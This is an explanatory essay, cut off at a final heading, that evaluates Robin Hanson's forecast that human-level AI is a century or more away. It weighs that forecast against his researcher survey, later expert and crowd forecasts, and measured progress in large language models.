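# Robin Hanson's 2019 forecast that human-level AI is a century or more away, and how it has fared

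## What Hanson forecast and what could count against it

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for more than a decade that human-level AI, meaning AI able to do almost everything a human mind can do, is a long way off. On 5 September 2019 he discussed the subject with Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence on when advanced AI might arrive. AI Impacts published the recording and transcript on 13 November. The summary that opens AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* gives his view that AI is "probably at least a century, perhaps multiple centuries away". In a blog post on the interview, Bergal (2019) contrasted this estimate with the fifty years that AI researchers tended to give, and thought it explained much of his disagreement with people who worried about AI.

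Hanson was once an AI enthusiast himself. As a graduate student in Chicago in the early 1980s, he read Douglas Lenat's papers on Eurisko, a program that devised and revised its own rules of thumb, and press reports that AI was about to transform the economy. He roughly believed them, as he recalled in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which his press list, George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, dates to 24 November 2022. In 1984 he left for Silicon Valley with master's degrees in physics and philosophy. He spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, so until about 1993, according to his George Mason University faculty page, *Robin D. Hanson*. He then earned a doctorate in social science at the California Institute of Technology and moved into economics, where much of his work has been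 on prediction markets.

### What he said in 2019

In the 2019 interview, it was the interviewers who described Hanson's timeline in centuries. Long reminded him of a 2012 calculation that had given at least a century and perhaps many centuries, and asked whether that was still roughly his timeline. Hanson gave no new number. He distinguished the median or mean date of arrival, which he thought most people would agree could be far off, from the chance of an early surprise, and spent his answer on that chance. Bergal later described his estimate to him as "at least a century or maybe centuries". He did not correct her, and went on to defend the logic of the 2012 calculation. It is therefore fair to attribute the estimate to him, but it came from an informal survey (the fraction survey, which asked AI researchers how much of the distance to human level their subfield had covered in twenty years),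 and he did not recalculate it in 2019.

AI Impacts had come to ask Hanson whether people should already be putting significant effort into reducing the risks of advanced AI. His answer depended largely on how far off he thought human-level AI was. He argued that people who wait will know more about the problem and, if they save their money in the meantime, will have more to spend on it, so early work needs a special justification. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk and once Hanson's co-blogger, had argued that a single AI system might improve itself so fast that nobody could intervene once it started. Hanson granted that this scenario would justify early work, because people would have to prepare beforehand, however uncertain the date. But he thought it much less likely than Yudkowsky did, though possible.

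Without such a scenario, he compared safety research in 2019 to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He argued that building up a research field makes sense only if the time it takes roughly matches the time until someone needs the field. He would still have kept some people on the subject, perhaps a dozen or a hundred, partly to keep asking whether the time had come. He also feared that decades of false alarms would lead the public to dismiss a true one. If human-level AI is twenty or thirty years away, much of this advice to wait was bad, which is one reason to check the forecast before its date arrives.

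### The argument from past booms

Hanson's case begins with the outside view, which means forecasting from similar past cases rather than from the details of the present one. In the interview he compared the boom under way in 2019 to earlier booms in excitement about thinking machines, in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. Each time, he said, people pointed mainly to impressive demonstrations of things no machine had done before. He did not dispute the demonstrations, only the conclusions people drew from them. In the 1960s many supposed that a machine able to master chess could do anything, because they had not appreciated how wide the range of other tasks was.

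AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, was the most prominent AI demonstration in the years before the interview. Hanson conceded that it was a jump, but judged it no odder than other jumps in seventy years of computing, and so "on trajectory". He thought it would look odd to anyone who expected every team to make equal progress at all times. He recalled an analysis in which Go programs had run ahead of trend when plotted against time, but stayed on trend when plotted against the computing power devoted to them. This defence is awkward for his forecast, because if results follow computing power, a rapid rise in spending on computers should bring rapid results without any break in the pattern.

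The record of booms is weak evidence for a delay as long as a century. There are only four or five, and Hanson has not always dated them the same way. In the 2022 podcast he spaced them about thirty years apart and added one in the 1910s. Those before 1950 must have been about machinery in general, since he says computers hardly mattered until then. Hanson also drew only a modest conclusion from such a record. He told the Future of Life Institute that if people have made the same kind of prediction five times and been wrong each time, the chance that they are right this time is maybe no more than one in five, which could still be high enough to deserve attention.

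To get from "probably not this time" to "not for a century", Hanson needed an estimate of the distance left and a reason to expect a steady pace. He took the distance from the fraction survey. He expected a steady pace because he thought progress in AI had low lumpiness, meaning that it comes mostly in many small steps rather than a few large jumps. If seventy years of research have brought the field halfway and progress is fairly even, the field is much less likely to cover the other half within five years than it would be if human-level AI were equally likely to arrive in any of the next two hundred years. Hanson claimed that people with long experience of AI could tell that the field was not close to human level, though he did not claim to know that it was exactly halfway.

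### Later statements

Hanson gave a definite date after the interview, in the article *When will computers be smarter than humans?* The magazine Return asked six people, including Hanson, for the year by which they gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence, defined as a machine that matches or exceeds most humans "in every learning, reasoning, or intellectual domain". His median was roughly 2150. His uncertainty was wide, but he was "pretty sure it won't be in the next thirty years" and would be happy to bet on that. The article no longer shows its original date, but he probably wrote his answer between 2021 and early 2023, because the article's examples of AI in the news are GPT-3 and DALL-E, which OpenAI announced in 2020 and January 2021, and he does not mention ChatGPT. His thirty years therefore end in the early 2050s.

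His reason there was that the world pays far more for human workers than for machines, far more for machines than for computers, and far more for computers than for AI, whose share had long been tiny and slow to rise. His practical test of human-level AI is whether it can replace most paid human work. He told the Future of Life Institute that another sign to watch for would be income going to computers and software matching or passing the income going to human workers. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he proposed insurance against mass job loss that could be triggered by the labour force participation rate falling from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years.

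These tests and the magazine's definition can give different results. A machine might equal most people in every intellectual domain and still hold few jobs because it costs too much, the law restricts it, or firms are slow to reorganise. Conversely, as Hanson observed in the podcast, many specialised programs could together take most of the income without any of them being general. His usage of "human-level AI" also includes brain emulations, computer models copied from actual human brains, which were the subject of his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. He guessed that emulations were a bit more likely to reach human level first than systems built on large language models (neural networks trained to predict text).

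Hanson did not change his mind about timing after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. In an Overcoming Bias post in early March 2023, he wrote that if past trends continued, the world economy would enter a transition "in the next few centuries", most likely because AI had come to dominate it. The economy might then double every few months instead of about every fifteen years, as it does now. He still thought it was too early to learn much about controlling such systems.

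Later that year, to judge by the dates in its arithmetic, his reasoning took a new turn. In Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* he argued that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy, and that falling birth rates will eventually shrink both. Suppose the economy doubles every D years until some switching date and afterwards halves every H years for ever. The shrinking economy has a finite total output, and a growing one would have produced the same total in

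T = D × log₂(1 + H/D) years.

With D at 23.9 and H at 60, T is about 43. Adding the thirty years before the switch gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace, as much as steady growth would have brought by about 2097. A faster fall in population gave 58 years and a slower one 92. After that much progress, innovation would pause, plausibly for many centuries, unless AI cheap enough to replace the missing workers arrives first. Hanson thought meeting this deadline would be "quite a challenge".

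If anything, this lengthens the forecast. A median of 2150 had allowed for about 125 more years of innovation at the usual rate, but the new model allows for only sixty to ninety. Someone who accepted both would have to conclude that human-level AI will more likely than not fail to arrive in that time, and will then be delayed until the population recovers. Hanson seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, an undated piece on Overcoming Bias, he expected a decline of several centuries to begin in about forty years, and gave only "off chances" to human-level AI arriving before then.

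Hanson again discussed the innovation pause, and the prospect of full human-level AI within sixty to ninety years, in *Is AGI Far?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution released on 27 February 2024. That July, in a debate on AI risk with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he still held that artificial general intelligence could take a hundred years, extrapolating from the rate at which AI was taking over human jobs. He does not appear to have published a shorter estimate since. His conclusion stayed about the same between 2019 and 2024, though his reasons for it shifted.

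### Scoring the forecast in 2026

People still do most paid work at the end of 2026, so by Hanson's practical test human-level AI has not arrived. He expected this, but so did most of those who disagreed with him, so it is very weak evidence for his forecast.

In the interview, Hanson gave the example of an average wait of two centuries with arrival equally likely in every year, which makes the chance 1 in 200 a year. Over the seven years since 2019, that adds up to 1 − 0.995⁷, or about 3.4%. At the same rate, the chance reaches 50% after about 138 years, around 2157, which is close to the median he later gave. Hanson considered even this rate too high for the early years, because with steady progress the wait might be 10% longer or shorter than two centuries, but hardly 95% shorter.

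A rival forecaster who in 2019 gave even odds of human-level AI within fifty years, again with a constant yearly chance, would have put about 91% on no arrival in the first seven years. The 1-in-200 rate implies 97%. An observer who began evenly split between the two forecasts should now favour the longer one by roughly 51.5 to 48.5. Against a bolder rival who gave even odds within twenty years, the split would still be only about 55 to 45.

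A useful test of Hanson's forecast has to examine the claims from which he derived his date, since many of them have consequences that were visible well before 2026. The estimate of a century depends most on researchers' sense of how much work remains and on the assumption that progress stays steady. If either is wrong, the date has little support, even if no one has yet built a human-level machine. For several of the claims, Hanson said what evidence would change his view.

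- Experienced researchers can tell how far AI has to go, and their account of past progress in their own area is a better guide than the dates they offer when asked for one. He added that they "pretty uniformly" said AI was not close, and that he would be very surprised to find one with broad experience who thought otherwise.
- Progress in AI is not very lumpy. A new design that made systems ten or a hundred times better would count heavily against this, and one worth 10% would not.
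- Intelligence consists mostly of many tools, none of them fully general. If one kind of system, trained in one way, came to handle a great variety of unrelated tasks, this would be hard to maintain.
- Computing power is not enough. Hanson's evidence was that computers had long since passed the estimated processing power of a cockroach, and later of a mouse, while no machine could do all that either animal does.
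- The current boom resembles the earlier ones. In the 2022 podcast he listed signs that would set it apart, among them a sharp change in the value of technology firms, and customers willing to pay for the new systems.
- Automation is changing the economy slowly, and AI accounts for a very small part of what the world pays for work. He wanted someone to keep tracking how automated each kind of American job is, so that a break in the trend would show.

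## Asking researchers how far they have come, and asking them for a date

Hanson's estimate of a century or more goes back to an August 2012 conference on uncertainty in AI, where he was presenting a paper on prediction markets. The other talks made him think about how far the field had come in about twenty years. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true, and thought 7.9% described an important event in the video. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive" for such a hard problem. He guessed that in those twenty years his own area, reasoning with probabilities, had covered 5–10% of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability.

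A few other people at the conference with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. Over the next five years, Hanson asked researchers he met at workshops, at private events and after talks the same question, and added their answers to his post. He had about fifteen by September 2017. In October 2013 he clarified that he wanted people to judge their field as they would have defined it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well. But with this definition, a new method that belongs to none of the old fields isn't counted until it spreads into them.

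The table gives some of the answers. The last column is what each implies if the field keeps its past speed.

| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
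| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that meet a set of conditions) | Past human level 20 years earlier | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | 180 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations humans can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

Most of the others answered 5% or 10%. Timothy Meese, who answered 5%, studies early vision in humans, so his answer may not measure progress in AI.

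### From a fraction to a date

If a field covers a fraction f of the distance to human-level AI in 20 years and continues at the same speed, it has 20(1 − f)/f years to go. AI Impacts' 2020 analysis *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, written mainly by Bergal, applied this formula to the answers Hanson had collected and got a median of 372 years from 2020. An answer of 5% in 2012 gives 380 years from then, or 372 from 2020, while an answer of 10% gives 172 from 2020. A researcher who cannot reliably tell 5% from 10% therefore cannot date human-level AI to within two centuries this way. Cardie and Kautz, who both judged progress in language, gave answers that differed by a factor of two.

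The assumption of constant speed matters even more. Suppose a field has covered 5% of the distance in the last twenty years. At constant speed, it needs another 380 years to finish. If its speed doubles every twenty years, it will cover 10%, 20% and 40% in the next three periods, reaching 75% after sixty years and finishing after about 66. If its speed doubles every ten years, it will finish after about 39.

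Hanson's respondents disagreed about whether progress was speeding up. AI Impacts counted nine who had commented on the pace, of whom four saw it rising, three saw no change and two saw it falling. An older summary, AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, mentions only one report of acceleration, but its table lists four. In 2012 nobody reported acceleration. The last three people to comment, in 2015 and 2016, all did, and they dated it to the previous two to five years, roughly when deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) took off. If they were right, Hanson began his survey just as the pace was changing, and then extrapolated the old pace.

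Extending the researchers' pace of progress for centuries also assumes that computing will keep getting cheaper as quickly as before. The progress they described took place while computing became several hundred times cheaper. If its price falls tenfold every eight years, 372 more years at the same pace would require over forty more tenfold falls, which is physically impossible. That much computing also seems far more than the task needs, since a human brain runs on about twenty watts. More likely, the last part of the distance takes less effort than the percentages suggest. Hanson could reply that researchers lack knowledge of how to build a mind, and that more computing would not supply it. But then he needs another reason to expect the pace of the 1990s and 2000s to hold for centuries.

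### Why Hanson trusted this question more

Researchers who give a date for human-level AI have usually named one within a few decades. In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson attributed this to people becoming overconfident when they estimate something abstract and far away. He said they overlook obstacles they would notice if they were thinking about concrete work. He added that researchers give different dates when the question changes, for example if they are asked when most people will lose their jobs.

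In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (2015), Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, had already considered why the two questions get different answers. She thought Hanson might be right, since people badly underestimate how long their own projects will take and do better when they extrapolate from similar past ones. But she also listed explanations that would make his survey much weaker evidence. He had gathered the answers in conversation and they matched his own opinion, so he may have encouraged people to agree with him. He had so few answers that they may have come from slow subfields by chance. Some respondents may also have counted steady exponential growth as "no acceleration", in which case it would be a mistake to assume constant speed when calculating a date from their answers.

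Hanson later wrote, in his answer for Return, that "we are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain". He was explaining why people keep thinking human-level AI is near, but the remark also counts against his own survey, which depends on researchers judging the same distance.

### The same question put to more people

AI Impacts put a version of Hanson's question to machine learning researchers in 2016. Each respondent compared the level of progress in their own area when they started, the level at the time of the survey, and the level needed for software to do the area's tasks about as well as a human. The constant-speed calculation, applied to 107 answers, gave a median of 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's survey. When AI Impacts asked directly for the date by which human-level machine intelligence was 50% likely, the median was also 36 years from 2020.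 Other wordings of the date question gave less consistent results. Still, this is some evidence against Hanson's explanation, because asking about concrete past work did not produce a longer estimate than asking about an abstract future.

When AI Impacts consulted Hanson in February 2020, he pointed out a different reason for the gap: he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. The median wait did rise sharply with experience, from 24 years among people with less than ten years in their area to 86 among those with at least ten and 142 among those with at least twenty. The last group had only eight members, but it is the closest match to Hanson's own sample. Its median supports "at least a century" but is less than half of his.

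It is less clear that the veterans' estimates are more reliable. If progress has sped up, as 67% of the 2016 respondents reported, someone who started twenty years ago is averaging in slow years that a newcomer never saw. But this can explain only part of the difference. If the pace doubles every decade, a researcher with five years' experience sees an average pace about 1.6 times the one a twenty-year veteran sees, while the waits of 24 and 142 years differ by a factor of six. Newcomers may overrate the advances they have witnessed, or eight people may be too few to tell. The 2016 sample also lacked some of Hanson's subfields, such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which may be necessary for human-level AI.

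AI Impacts repeated the question in its October 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median had fallen to 19 years. Grace and colleagues consider this an overestimate because it ignores acceleration, which 60% of respondents reported, while 17% thought progress had been faster in the first half of their careers. The typical respondent had spent only five years in their area, so Hanson's objection about experience applies here too. However, time in the field had no significant effect on the dates people gave for human-level AI.

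They also doubt that the result is much evidence about AI as a whole. The areas include both methods, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and abilities, such as speech recognition. A few successful methods could automate every task even if most other methods stayed far below human level. For its calculation, AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches that level, and there is no strong reason to pick the median.

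### The dates researchers give

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its expert surveys lists four, from 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Their main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question covers full automation of labour, when the same holds for every occupation. Both are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fit a curve to each set of answers and average the curves.

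| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation, 10% chance | Full automation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI barely moved in the six years to 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in the year that included the release of ChatGPT. The sample also changed, from authors at two conferences to authors at six publication venues, but the new groups held similar opinions to the old. The dates seem to have kept moving earlier in the next wave, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024. Its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

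Hanson complained that researchers who give dates are too optimistic. Some of their forecasts for narrower tasks can now be checked, and several were too pessimistic. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, researchers in 2022 expected AI to be able to write simple Python code around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. In the 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a famous unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

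Not all of the evidence goes against Hanson. Researchers gave later dates in 2023 than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both years. They had apparently come to think their earlier answers were too optimistic.

### How much the wording matters

Hanson was clearly right that the wording of the question affects the forecast. In 2023 the 50% date for full automation was 69 years later than the one for HLMI, although a machine that does every task better than people should be able to do every job. The gap exceeded sixty years in all three surveys. A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Respondents who chose the year by which HLMI would be 50% likely put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

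Grace, Stewart and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between tasks and jobs. Their preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), suggests that working through examples may have changed respondents' expectations, which would fit Hanson's theory well. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to give dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation likely to be among the last automated. The preprint also suggests that some respondents may have had adoption in mind despite the instructions, or may have considered physical work only when asked about jobs.

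But the fraction question is also concrete, and in 2023 answers to it implied 19 years, much closer to the 24 for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation, so concreteness alone does not make forecasts longer. Thinking about whole jobs may lengthen them, and Hanson's practical test is about jobs. Someone seeking expert support for his estimate could cite the 2116 date for full automation, 97 years after the interview, as fairly as his critics cite the 2047 date for HLMI.

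Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the data partly because people quoted the HLMI date far more often than the other. He combined the two questions into one estimate. In the results quoted by Grilo (2025), in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, the median expert gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of experts gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% for 2048. Because experts disagree so widely, Adamczewski advises summarising the survey with a range instead of a single date. Hanson's century falls just outside the range he proposes.

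### Crowd forecasts and the 2026 expert panel

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, has had two main questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI) since 2020. The easier one requires a single system to pass a Turing test by conversing like a human, solve puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam and learn an old Atari game. The harder one requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with adversarial judges, score highly on exam questions in many subjects, solve interview-level programming problems and assemble a model car.

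Longterm Wiki, a secondary compilation, reports that the Metaculus median was fifty years away in 2020 and later moved to 2031, with a 25% chance by 2027. The median shifted more than the researchers' 50% date for HLMI, but it has limited bearing on Hanson's forecast because a machine could meet all of Metaculus's conditions without being able to hold a job. One commenter on Grilo's post argued that a system that was clearly not a general intelligence could pass Metaculus's test.

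The Forecasting Research Institute uses a definition closer to Hanson's. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Its panel includes AI scientists, economists and people in industry and policy, along with superforecasters, who have strong records at predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the median expert's date as 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

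These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Before giving a year, panellists gave the probability of that happening, and the median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Combining the two answers gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median somewhere in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it multiplies medians of separate answers. The experts leave a 20% chance that their panel will not recognise AGI this century, and their definition excludes physical work, which Hanson's test includes. Even so, they differ greatly from Hanson, whose median of 2150 implies less than an even chance by 2100.

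Questions about what a panel will agree on have their own difficulties. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report after a critic found an error in how it had handled such a question, according to the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### What a shorter forecast proves

Forecasters have generally moved their dates earlier since 2020, which shows that AI has progressed faster than they expected, but not that the new dates are right. One group's median moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. That group has not found a reliable way to date human-level AI, and there is little more reason to trust 2047 than there was to trust 2060. Forecasters also react to the same news and read one another, so surveys that move together are not independent evidence. Hanson would have expected forecasts to shorten anyway, as they did in earlier booms.

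Opinion has also swung over short periods. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes how many experts' forecasts had lengthened by late 2025, but the mood reversed within about two months when coding agents improved. He thinks such moods shift partly independently of the technology. The most recent large revision at least has a specific cause. In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose it. In August the most bullish of them had given even odds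 of this before 2029. If they are right, Hanson's timeline is almost certainly wrong, and that will be clear within years rather than decades.

Short-range forecasts are a better guide to whom to trust, because many of them can already be checked. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd, who sits on the panel, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters had also correctly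 expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

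## Whether language models broke the pattern Hanson expected

Hanson's forecast depends on two claims about AI. One is that progress comes in many small steps, so a field with far to go will not get there suddenly. The other is that intelligence consists of a great many tools, most of them specialised, so no single discovery supplies much of it. He defended both claims in September 2019, eight months before OpenAI published GPT-3.

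### Small steps and many tools

Hanson's best measure of lumpiness was citations, which count how often later papers refer to an earlier one. He told AI Impacts that the most-cited papers in any academic field receive a fairly small share of all its citations, and that the distribution is much the same across fields. This holds even in mathematics, which people picture as a few deep theorems. He also recalled a graph of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, which has some jumps, but the biggest make up a small part of the total improvement. He thought this was because a big idea usually needs many small ones to make it work, and people find those gradually. He thought AlphaGo fitted the same pattern once one allowed for the computing power behind it.

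He made a similar argument about tools. In schools, jobs and firms, most of the value comes from specific tools and relatively little from the most general ones, and he saw no reason for minds to differ. He compared the brain to a program of 100,000 lines that spends 90% of its time running 100 of them. Since the brain runs everything in parallel, those 100 lines would fill 90% of its volume. A scientist who understood nearly all of the tissue could therefore still understand very little of the program.

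This is why he thought computing power was not enough and used animals as the test. AI Impacts was considering whether neural networks could match bees on a few isolated mental tasks. Hanson wanted an artificial bee that could live in a hive, or at least a simulated insect that survived predators and parasites in a complicated world. He said of a machine that only reproduced the bee's dance, smell and touch, "That's cute, but it's not doing the bee." He also expected researchers to solve any narrow challenge within about a month of seeing it, so a long list of beaten benchmarks would not have impressed him much.

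*Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, a detailed reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes the use of citations to judge how suddenly new abilities arrive. In 2002 Grigori Perelman announced a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which had been open for about a century. He built on Richard Hamilton's ideas from the 1980s, but until the proof appeared nobody knew whether those ideas were on the right track or how many steps remained. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was a similar surprise. Citations in mathematics and engineering kept their usual distribution throughout. The objection seems right, because citations measure how widely a field spreads its credit, not how suddenly a new ability arrives.

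The reply does not address the nature of intelligence, but Hanson described the main alternative to his own view, in which a learning method finds the specialised tools by itself. Engineers would then write one general training procedure, and the other 100,000 lines would come from data. He said that much depends on whether a system like those of 2019 could do nearly everything if it were "big enough and had enough data and computing power". He doubted it because evolution had spent a long time finding the brain's special-purpose parts, and he thought no easy learning algorithm would find them outside the environment that had shaped them.

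Hanson could be right about the tools a mind contains and still be wrong about when human-level AI will arrive. Centuries is a reasonable guess if engineers have to discover those tools one at a time, but if training produces them, their number is a poor guide to how long the work will take.

### What larger models learned

GPT-3 was the first strong evidence on this point. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI described training a network with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict text. They then tested it on tasks it had not been specifically trained for, placing a few worked examples before each question. It added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers about 80% of the time, but five-digit numbers less than 10% of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters added two-digit numbers correctly only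 about half the time, and the larger version did better without an added arithmetic tool.

GPT-4 followed in March 2023. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated US bar exam, where its predecessor had scored around the bottom tenth. Martínez (2024) found that this ranking overstated GPT-4's performance, and placed it at about the 62nd percentile of first-time test takers. That is still a large gain, and GPT-4 also did well on school exams in biology, history and economics without specific training for any of them.

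The next large gain came from a change of method. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. On that year's qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for OpenAI's best earlier model. Hanson could fairly count this as another innovation that went beyond scale. But this one innovation improved performance in mathematics, programming and science together, whereas if his view were right, we would expect separate advances in each.

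The program that impressed Hanson in 2012 wrote sentences about short videos, using separate parts to find objects, track them, recognise the action and compose the sentence. Human judges had found only about a quarter of its sentences true. Current models describe video with the same network that writes code and answers legal questions. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 84.6% on Video-MMMU, a test that asks university-level questions about lecture videos. Human experts had scored about 74%. The 2012 and 2025 results are not directly comparable, because the 2012 judges rated free descriptions and Video-MMMU marks answers to set questions. Still, a program that was so often wrong about short clips could not have attempted the later test. In 2012 Hanson described the field as making steady progress but having "a long way to go". It covered most of that distance in thirteen years,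 mostly by abandoning the purpose-built parts.

### Smooth progress can be fast

Hanson's test for lumpiness was whether a better architecture (the overall design of a system) could improve performance tenfold or more. As a young AI researcher, he had noticed that researchers emphasized architecture in their papers, but the systems that worked well mostly did so because someone had put a lot of effort into them.

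The obvious candidate for breaking the pattern is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all large language models use. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that it was equivalent to a 3- to 46-fold increase in computing power. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By removing the main innovations from small models, they could explain a gain of less than tenfold, and they attributed less than another tenfold to other known innovations. Most of the remaining gain that they could explain came from replacing an older design with the transformer, whose advantage grows as models get bigger.

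That appears to meet Hanson's standard, but it did not produce the scenario he was arguing against, in which one team finds a better design and is suddenly a hundred times ahead of everybody else. The transformer's advantage was modest at the scale of 2017 and grew over several years as firms spent more on computing. Google had also published the design, so its competitors could use it.

Progress since then does look like many small steps. The best-known measure of it is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a given success rate. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's original paper, from March 2025, estimated that the horizon at a 50% success rate was about nine seconds for GPT-3 and five minutes for GPT-4. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours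 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

The steps have been coming faster. Greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but took about 185 days to double in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might produce a leap in 2025, but he saw no very large jump. Hanson would have predicted the absence of a leap but not the shorter doubling time, at least if he expected past speeds to continue.

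This matters because his argument assumes that smooth progress is also steady. A field that is halfway there could still finish within five years if its pace increases. Opus 4.6 could do twelve-hour tasks in February 2026. Tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, are 167 times as long, a gap of 7.4 doublings. At 210 days per doubling, models would close the gap in about four years, and at 135 days in under three. Neither path contains a jump. A machine that can do year-long programming tasks would not necessarily be at human level, but the calculation shows that we can't infer much about dates from the absence of lumps.

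The pace may have risen again since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the estimate has a wide range, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the estimate is hard for outsiders to assess.

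The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. When METR (2026) expanded its task collection in January, it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for such uncertainties in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

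A subtler problem is that lengthening tasks by the same factor doesn't always make them harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people thirty minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models made most of that easier progress between GPT-4 and o1. The growth in time horizons therefore overstates progress in those years and understates it since 2025.

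### Famous proofs and ordinary office work

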